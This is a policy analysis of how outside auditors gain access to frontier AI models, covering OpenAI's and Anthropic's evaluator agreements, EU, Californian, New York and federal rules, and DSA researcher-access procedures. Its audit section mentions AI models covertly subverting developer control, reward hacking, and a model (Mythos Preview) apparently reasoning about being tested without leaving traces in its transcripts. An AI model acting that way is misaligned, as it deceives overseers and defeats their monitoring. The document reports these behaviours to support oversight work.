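OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic, based on the terms the companies and evaluators have described.

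| Auditor and company | Subject | Models and material | Inside of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, starting with AI's effect on the pace of research | Internal tools and systems, a private risk report, other unpublished data | Depends on what Anthropic's risk team can use |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | Not on OpenAI's list for the first stage |
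| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Replies from saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | Not on OpenAI's list |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Not on Transluce's list |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models under study, on Goodfire's own software | Yes |

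Apollo's is the most ambitious of the OpenAI assessments. Six people will work within the company for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, which means covertly undermining the developer's control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
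3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Basing an audit on claims like these makes it easier to decide what access the auditor needs. Checking the first claim requires training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which OpenAI has agreed to provide, and checking the third requires logs of internal use. The fourth is harder to check because a model could reason about subversion without writing any of it down, as Mythos Preview often did when it recognised a test, and its transcripts would then show no sign of it. Apollo plans to report on the fourth claim in its second report, so it may still obtain activations for that stage. Without them, Apollo could show that it can detect some subversive reasoning, but it would struggle to show that it detects all of it.

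METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest using reinforcement learning. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within that run and can generate replies from versions of the model saved during training. This should help METR find out when an unwanted behavior appeared and whether OpenAI's monitors detected it. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR won't see problems that arose in other runs. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for another test of the company's monitoring.

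The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are the most detailed and the most restrictive. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They will review the tests that OpenAI runs after training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and can use some of their own tools on the models OpenAI provides. At least one is available only inside OpenAI, and Transluce can't publish results about it. Transluce will see only a selection of the tests, so its conclusions will depend on how representative that selection is. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

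Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which in practice requires access to at least the models' activations. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Of the four organisations, Goodfire has the clearest access to model internals but is the least focused on informing the public. The arrangement shows that OpenAI can give outsiders this kind of access when it sees a benefit, which weakens any claim that doing so is impractical. The other three organisations may have needed it less for the questions they agreed to study.

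OpenAI also uses an ambiguous word, "checkpoints", to describe the access it offers. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. An auditor with access to one might be able to load it, record its activations and fine-tune a copy, or might only be able to send it prompts. The terms of METR's access mention sampling, which means generating replies.

### Staff, devices and requests for more access

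OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since these people will see unreleased models. But a company could also use it to keep out a difficult investigator. An agreement can guard against this by limiting the grounds for rejection and requiring the company to give its reason. OpenAI also has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which restrict what assessors can do for a time after they finish.

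Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, in a temporary workspace at its offices. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Working on the company's devices leaves fewer sensitive files on an evaluator's own systems, which attackers target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

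Transluce has to ask OpenAI for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to its contact person, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If those appeals fail, it can take the matter to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

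This is better than leaving the last word to the manager whose work is under review. But the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms provide no appeal to anyone outside the organisation. Transluce's other protection is that it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That should discourage petty refusals, but readers will learn of a refusal only when the report comes out, which is too late to help that assessment.

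Charnock and colleagues propose instead that evaluators get anything they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. An unanswered request would count against the company, whereas under Transluce's terms it leaves the auditor without access. They also recommend escalating serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body when the company's own governance has failed.

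### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics objected to OpenAI's programme within days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

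The rules on conversations drew particular criticism. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. This makes Apollo a poor channel for an employee who wants to raise a concern without management knowing. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

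Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access rather than being hired for a specific job, and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak may have a grievance over the firing, but also saw firsthand what outside investigators needed.

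OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

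Apollo presented the agreement as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and stressed that OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and the questions are worth asking, but says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge when it presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

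The critics are right that OpenAI didn't keep its promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and employees don't usually need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. The assessments could still be useful. Apollo could learn a great deal from training data and unreleased models in four months without reading Slack. The restrictions will do the most harm where the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for, because a chance remark or an old message thread may be the only clue.

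### Why companies limit access

The companies' main reason for restricting evaluators is confidentiality. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Confidentiality is also a reason to embed evaluators, because the company can show a few trusted people evidence that it wouldn't show to everyone. But evaluators who work on site come across information unrelated to their audit, such as a conversation about next year's models, and they will pick up more of it if they can move around freely.

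Charnock and colleagues mention two other concerns. An evaluator might uncover something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to legal action, and helping evaluators takes up the time of staff who have other work to do. They suggest ways to reduce each cost:

- To protect secrets, companies can supervise evaluators, keep them physically apart from unrelated work and limit what they take off site.
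- To manage legal risk, the two sides can agree in advance on how they will handle publication and any legal demand for the findings.
- To save time, they can use standard contracts and appoint a staff member to coordinate the assessment.

Confidentiality is a good reason to require evaluators to use company devices and to keep them out of unrelated projects. It is a weaker reason to restrict which employees may discuss the audited model with a vetted auditor, who already has access to much of the same sensitive material. Fear of embarrassment does not justify narrowing an audit, because audits exist partly to find what the company would rather not hear. A company that refuses a request should therefore have to say which of these concerns applies, so that others can tell a security precaution from an attempt to avoid bad news.

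### What a voluntary agreement can achieve

The main advantage of these agreements is speed. METR started working with Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, and its first assessment came out three weeks later. OpenAI took about two months to announce its agreements. Companies can also offer more than a cautious legislator might demand. For example, OpenAI could offer METR access to a training checkpoint without waiting for a law to define the term.

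The company's control over which questions evaluators examine is harder to fix. OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An evaluator confined to these important subjects will not discover, say, that the company protects its weights badly, and is much less likely to find problems that nobody had thought to ask about. The GovAI paper argues that embedded assessments should eventually cover security too, and should leave room to find such unexpected problems.

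Gyges raises a more basic objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak here, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges made this objection a month before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, so it concerns voluntary access in general rather than the details of the agreement. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is not independent enough to serve as a check.

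Embarrassment might deter a company from ending the access. A company that removed its evaluators after promising them employee-like access would have to explain itself to customers, politicians and its own staff. That pressure is real, but OpenAI's case suggests it has limits. The company offered much less than its chief executive had promised, critics said so in the national press, and OpenAI answered that access would deepen over time.

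Relying on one favoured evaluator creates another weakness. If only METR can see the evidence, nobody else outside Anthropic can check METR's interpretation. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication could plausibly be read in more than one way, so a second team might well have reached a different view. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

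Better drafting would help with some of these problems. Terms such as "white-box access", "employee-like access" and "checkpoints" are open to dispute, so the contract should name the permitted operations instead. It should also set a deadline for answering requests, require a reason for each refusal, and fix a minimum term. An auditor with four guaranteed months may be in a stronger position than one with ongoing access that the company can end at will. If the company ends the agreement early, the auditor should be free to announce this at once and to say what work was left unfinished.

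## What AI laws require companies to show outsiders

A company can refuse to sign an audit agreement or let one lapse. A law could take away that choice, but as of early December 2026 no law in force in the EU, California or New York gives an external auditor of a general-purpose AI model the right to run computations on its weights. The European Commission can demand access to such a model for itself or for experts it appoints. This power probably extends to the weights, although the law doesn't mention them. The California and New York laws require companies to publish documents and report serious incidents.

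A law can require an audit without giving the auditor access to the model itself. New York City, for example, bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, which requires only the tool's outputs. Access can also depend on who wants it, since a regulator may be able to demand access that an independent researcher can't apply for.

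| Instrument | Who must submit to an audit | Who audits | Access to the model | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (enforceable since August 2026) | Any provider of a general-purpose model that the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission or experts it appoints | APIs or other technical means, including source code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
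| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Evaluators the company selects | "Adequate", with model internals where appropriate | None of its own, but a breach weakens the company's case that it complies with the Act |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Nobody | Nobody | None | Up to $1 million per violation of its disclosure rules |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | Nobody | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
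| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | The largest developers, if it passes | Independent auditors | No right unless it passes | None unless it passes |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Its six signatories | An auditor the company hires | Left to the contract | None |

### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category.

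The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It normally starts by asking the company for documents and information. Under Article 92, it can then evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough to tell whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives. It may also discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company before demanding access. In the demand, it must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

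The Commission can ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets a program send prompts to a model and receive its replies. Source code shows how the company trains and runs the model, but does not contain its weights. Weight-level access would therefore have to count as "further appropriate technical means". An interface that runs the Commission's programs on the weights easily fits the description. A company could still argue that a particular request was not appropriate, and no court has ruled on what the phrase covers.

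The company could also object under Article 78, which allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. To get activations, the AI Office might therefore have to explain why prompts and replies would not be enough. The same article requires authorities to protect the data they obtain with adequate cybersecurity and to delete it when they no longer need it. These duties would be a heavy burden if the AI Office held a copy of a frontier model, so it has good reason to run its tests on the company's machines.

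A company that withholds access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is itself an infringement, so the Commission would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. Depending on what it finds, the Commission can also require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### Experts who act for the Commission

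The Commission can appoint experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of any AI provider, and be able to work carefully and objectively. The independence requirement could rule out some of the most experienced candidates, such as Goodfire, which has Anthropic as an investor and OpenAI as a partner.

Appointed experts have no right of access of their own and rely on the Commission's. They cannot choose which model to examine, and Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets and source code. The AI Act gives university researchers no way to apply for access, for example to test a model's activations, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data from large online platforms.

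The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and there seems to be no public record of an Article 92 evaluation since then. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including the selection of experts, to implementing rules. Anyone who wants weight-level access under the article should focus on those rules, because they are the natural place to specify which operations are permitted and where the work happens.

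Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools and medical devices, need approval from a notified body, usually a private certification firm that a national authority has designated. Annex VII allows this body access to the trained model "including its relevant parameters", but only if the body gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable ways to check the system. This is very close to a private auditor's right to the weights, but it applies only to the system under certification, and the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

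The provision is still a useful precedent. EU lawmakers accepted that a private body might need access to a company's parameters, and allowed it as a last resort. A drafter could apply the same test to general-purpose models.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk but lets them do the evaluations themselves. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the Act, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. A signatory can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators and found none who qualified. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing, adequate information security, and a commitment to protect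 confidential information.

After release, signatories must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
- its chains of thought
- the version with the fewest safety measures

The company can give evaluators access to the model through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the parameters for download. It must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. That policy can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

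These terms are better than many auditors could negotiate, but none of them requires access to model internals. The Code mentions that evaluation teams may need activations, gradients and output probabilities, where appropriate. The company is the first to judge what is appropriate, and it also sets the criteria for selecting evaluators. An evaluator it rejects can complain to the AI Office, but the Code gives that evaluator no right to access.

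While the Code was still in draft, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued for more access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They wanted evaluators to have controlled access to model internals and to information about the origins of training data. They compared black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope, which is a little unfair, since black-box methods later did better than the comparison suggests in the experiments with planted secrets. Their reply to the common objection that there are too few evaluators to make external assessments mandatory is more persuasive. They think early decisions about auditing will shape the industry's habits, so waiting for a mature profession could entrench poor practice. They would begin with the highest-stakes models and uses.

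The Code binds only companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can still use Article 92 against it.

### California and New York

The main requirements of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe in the framework how they use third parties to assess those risks, and disclose in their reports on new models how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that hardly involved outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million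 for each violation.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. A company could cite this duty to refuse an auditor access. The argument would be weak if the auditor worked on the company's own machines and took no copy, since the company would have authorised the access. A future access law should still address it by stating that supervised audits are compatible with security duties.

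The law's incident rules are also narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because the law defines critical safety incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The only external investigation therefore took place on OpenAI's terms. Three researchers worked from seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A law on incident investigations could at least have given them the right to query the model.

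New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and broadly follows SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require an external audit either.

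Officials in both states might be able to obtain more from a company through an ordinary investigation, for instance by subpoena. But these powers help a government pursue a suspected violation and don't give outside auditors routine access.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, says it concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models.

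Members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI has since endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This suggests that at least one large developer accepts compulsory audits in principle, though agreeing to be audited is a much smaller concession than agreeing to open its weights.

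If an audit law isn't specific enough about access, the auditor has to negotiate for it with a client that can hire someone else. Financial auditors can partly counter this problem. When a client withholds important evidence, they can decline to give an opinion and explain why, which worries investors. A frontier AI law could require the auditor to publish a similar statement. This requirement would work best if the law also limited the company's freedom to replace the auditor.

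The bill could also override state rules. It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a June draft of that proposal could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act likewise aims to replace differing state standards with uniform national ones. This may benefit auditors on balance, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act give them no access. But if Congress overrides the state laws and then settles for superficial audits, states will find it harder to try something stronger.

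### The White House Accord

American companies have now promised audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone.

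At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed on dates. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which signed through its AI business, xAI) are to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place and aim to have a board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

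Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, whereas the December statement refers to monitoring model safety. These could be quite different jobs. An accounting firm could do the first by reading policies, sampling logs and interviewing staff, without prompting the model. The second seems to require testing the models, perhaps continuously. A company that prefers the first job because it is cheaper can cite the Accord's wording in support.

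The Accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from formal qualifications, but the criticism is correct. Under the Accord, a firm could apparently be hired to audit controls it helped design.

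Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that would make such differences visible. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second, which uses more non-public information, as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels are not yet feasible. If each of the six companies had to state the level of its audit, readers could at least tell whether the auditors had reviewed paperwork or examined the models.

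The Accord has no legal sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the Accord allows for future laws in vague terms and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor negotiating a contract can't cite any clause in the Accord that requires access to the weights. The deadline still gives the auditor some leverage, because six companies need to hire somebody within the month.

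### The British and American institutes

Governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have examined unreleased models by agreement with the companies. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had let both test its models with and without safeguards, and had shared the scores its filters gave their attacks. OpenAI said it gave the UK institute similar help, including access to the reasoning of the model that monitors for unsafe use. Even so, the testers mostly work by sending text to the models and reading the text that comes back.

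An institute can download the weights of openly released models. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran them on its own servers. A government body may therefore know more about the internals of a foreign competitor's model than about those of a domestic one.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on government access to the most capable models before release. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, but the signed version cut it to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Thirty days would still be a great improvement on the week or less that the British institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a longer window doesn't by itself give the government deeper access, and the order creates no right for private auditors.

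### Whether a government should audit or host

A public body acting as auditor doesn't depend on fees from the company, and lawmakers can give it powers to compel cooperation that no private firm would have. Its staff can hold security clearances and use classified intelligence about what attackers can do. This matters most for tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon or break into critical infrastructure, where the test questions may be secret.

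The main practical objection to relying on governments alone is that they may lack the technical expertise, staff and speed to audit AI models, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors. AI companies can pay interpretability researchers far more than a ministry can, and the methods change within months. Governments can reduce this problem by appointing outside experts, as Article 92 allows.

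Political independence is harder to secure. Under a bipartisan bill incorporated into the draft Great American AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint CAISI's director, who would oversee evaluations of American systems and those of competitors. An administration that wants American companies to win may be unhappy with a harsh report on one of them, or pleased if the report is about a company it dislikes.

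Hosting the weights in a government facility is a separate proposal with a worse balance of risks. The company would give up sole custody, and the state would hold a working copy of a model that its military and intelligence services might want to use. Thieves would have a second place to attack. Foreign companies would probably refuse, and might ask why they should trust one government's servers but not another's. A government host makes more sense if the company's own premises are insecure, or if auditors have reason to think the company would tamper with the tests.

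Governments can also supervise auditors without running the tests themselves. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that national bodies, such as AI safety institutes, accredit the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Neither proposal would oblige a company to admit an accredited auditor, so a law would still have to require this. The law could have the company run the auditor's programs on its own machines, so the state would not need to take custody of the weights.

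## Vetting researchers and ruling on their requests under EU platform law

No AI law yet gives an independent auditor a right to study a model's internals, but EU law already lets public authorities order online platforms to share private data with outsiders. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an authority vets a researcher, approves a project, and then tells a platform such as TikTok what data to provide. The procedure opened in late October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 nobody had received any data through it. It therefore offers a design to borrow from, but doesn't yet show that compelled access works.

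### Public and non-public data

Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two ways for researchers to get data from these services.

Article 40(12) covers data that users can already see, such as public posts. Academics and staff of non-profit organisations can apply directly to the platform for this data. Article 40(4) covers data that the platform keeps private. To get it, researchers must work for a research organisation and apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises platforms under the DSA. If the authority approves the application, they become "vetted researchers" for that one project.

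Article 40(4) is the closer model for access to weights. Its detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which gives an open-ended list of what researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, results of tests on new features, and archives of moderated content.

### An application that failed

Two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes what happened to their application. The team wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to obtain through TikTok's research interface, and for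 private material such as reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The text of the law, available in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, sets seven conditions:

1. The researchers belong to a research organisation. EU copyright law supplies the definition, which covers universities and other research bodies that are non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research, or have a recognised public-interest mission.
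2. They are independent from commercial interests.
3. They disclose who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential, and they describe how.
5. The data and the time frames they request are necessary and proportionate.
6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU, or the measures that platforms take against those risks.
7. They commit to publishing the results free of charge.

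The team applied through the Dutch authority, which could only give an opinion. The decision was up to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. The regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, which is the normal legal limit.

The application failed on five of the seven conditions. The regulator wanted more information about the team's commercial independence, security measures, choice of data and time frames, and plans for publishing without exposing personal data. The team's members worked full time at two universities, but they also failed to prove that they belonged to a research organisation, because their supporting documents were not in English or Irish. The regulator assesses documents only in those languages, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

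A quick check that the application was complete could have revealed the language problem in the first week. A procedure for granting access to model weights should begin with such a check, so that auditors don't wait four months to learn that they need a translation.

Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blamed themselves for the refusal. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, when they were asking an authority for a legal order that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They had also applied before much of the official guidance existed. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the publication of the Irish guidance on 20 February, the day after the refusal.

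### From approval to data

If the Irish regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", an order that TikTok would have had to obey. A reasoned request sets the date when access must begin, when it ends, and the method of access. The regulator also publishes an overview of each request, where later applicants can see what others have obtained.

The authority chooses the method of access case by case. It can have the data sent to the researchers or require a secure research environment, a system where they can analyse the data but not remove it. The platform or a third party can run this system. The authority has to consider the platform's trade secrets and security, but the method must still allow the researchers to achieve their aims.

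The delegated act addresses some ways a platform could make access useless. The operator of a secure environment must provide enough computing power for the project. Platforms must supply documentation that explains the data, and they can't restrict which analytical tools researchers use unless the reasoned request says so. Auditors of AI models would need similar guarantees. For example, they could not train their own probe if they had only a company's standard dashboard.

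If a vetted researcher stops meeting the conditions for approval, the authority can end their access after giving them a chance to respond.

### When the platform objects

A platform has 15 days to ask the authority to amend a reasoned request, and can do so on only two grounds. It can say that it does not have access to the data, or that providing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Either way, it must propose at least one alternative, which can be another means of access or other data that would serve the purpose of the request.

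If TikTok had objected that sharing its enforcement guidelines would help spammers avoid detection, it could have offered to let the researchers read the guidelines under supervision, or to provide a version without the detection thresholds. The regulator would then have had 15 days to decide.

For objections based on security or secrecy, the authority considers three things:

- whether the platform has substantiated the vulnerabilities
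- how likely and how severe the harm would be
- how far the chosen method of access already reduces the risk

The last of these prevents a platform from winning by citing the harm that a leak from a researcher's laptop would cause, when the researcher would only see the data in a secure environment. The delegated act also says that commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal. They are a reason to change how the platform provides access, for instance by adding security requirements.

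The authority can consult experts who have no ties to the researchers or the platform. If the platform disagrees with the decision, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The authority does not have to take part, and the researchers can join only if the authority invites them. If mediation fails, the authority's decision stands. Either side can also go to court. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, a platform can challenge a reasoned request through the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act.

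| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | The authority in the country where the platform has its EU base | 80 working days, or longer if the authority gives reasons |
| Request an amendment | Platform | 15 days after receiving the reasoned request |
| Rule on the amendment | Authority | 15 days |
| Request mediation | Platform | 5 working days after the ruling |
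| Appoint a mediator and begin | Authority and platform | 20 working days after the request for mediation |
| Complete the mediation | Authority and platform | 40 working days |

If every step took the maximum time allowed, a dispute would last nearly eight months, not counting extensions or court cases. That delay might be tolerable for a study of a past election, but an AI company could release a model and replace it in that time.

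### Results since October 2025

Before the procedure opened, the Irish regulator surveyed 116 researchers. Of these, 103 intended to apply within the first year and expected to submit a total of 602 applications, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. By 19 May 2026, authorities across the EU had received only 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That figure does not separate refusals from applications still under review, so it can't show whether the Dutch team's experience was typical.

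*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained access by then. On 16 September Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, gave a keynote on the DSA at a conference in Hamburg. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), an account of the keynote, reports that the authorities had still not approved any application for non-public data. There seems to be no public report of an approval since.

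Applications have so far stalled at vetting, and platforms have received no reasoned requests that they could contest. The rules on contesting requests, which are the most relevant ones for model weights, are therefore untested, and nobody knows how often platforms will claim trade secrets or how the authorities will respond.

Part of the delay probably comes from relying on one small authority. When applications opened, Ireland's authority was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered by Article 40. Goanta and Iamnitchi say that national authorities have limited resources, and that poorly prepared applications like theirs add to the queue. Bruns says that the authorities discuss applications with researchers over several rounds before considering them for approval. This should reduce refusals over trivial defects, but it takes staff time.

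The law is new and the first applicants lacked guidance, so the slow start doesn't prove that compelled access is a bad idea. But METR began work at Anthropic about a month after a voluntary pledge, while researchers with a legal route to platform data had received none after more than ten months. A legislator who wants auditors to get access to weights quickly should fund and staff the vetting body before applications open.

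### Enforcement on public data

The Commission has brought several cases over researcher access, all of them about public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data themselves and that X's application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The fine also covered X's paid verification badges and its advertising archive.

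Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee later released a document about the fine and called it a secret censorship ruling. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes that the DSA requires publication anyway, and that the document helps show how the Commission interprets the duty to share public data.

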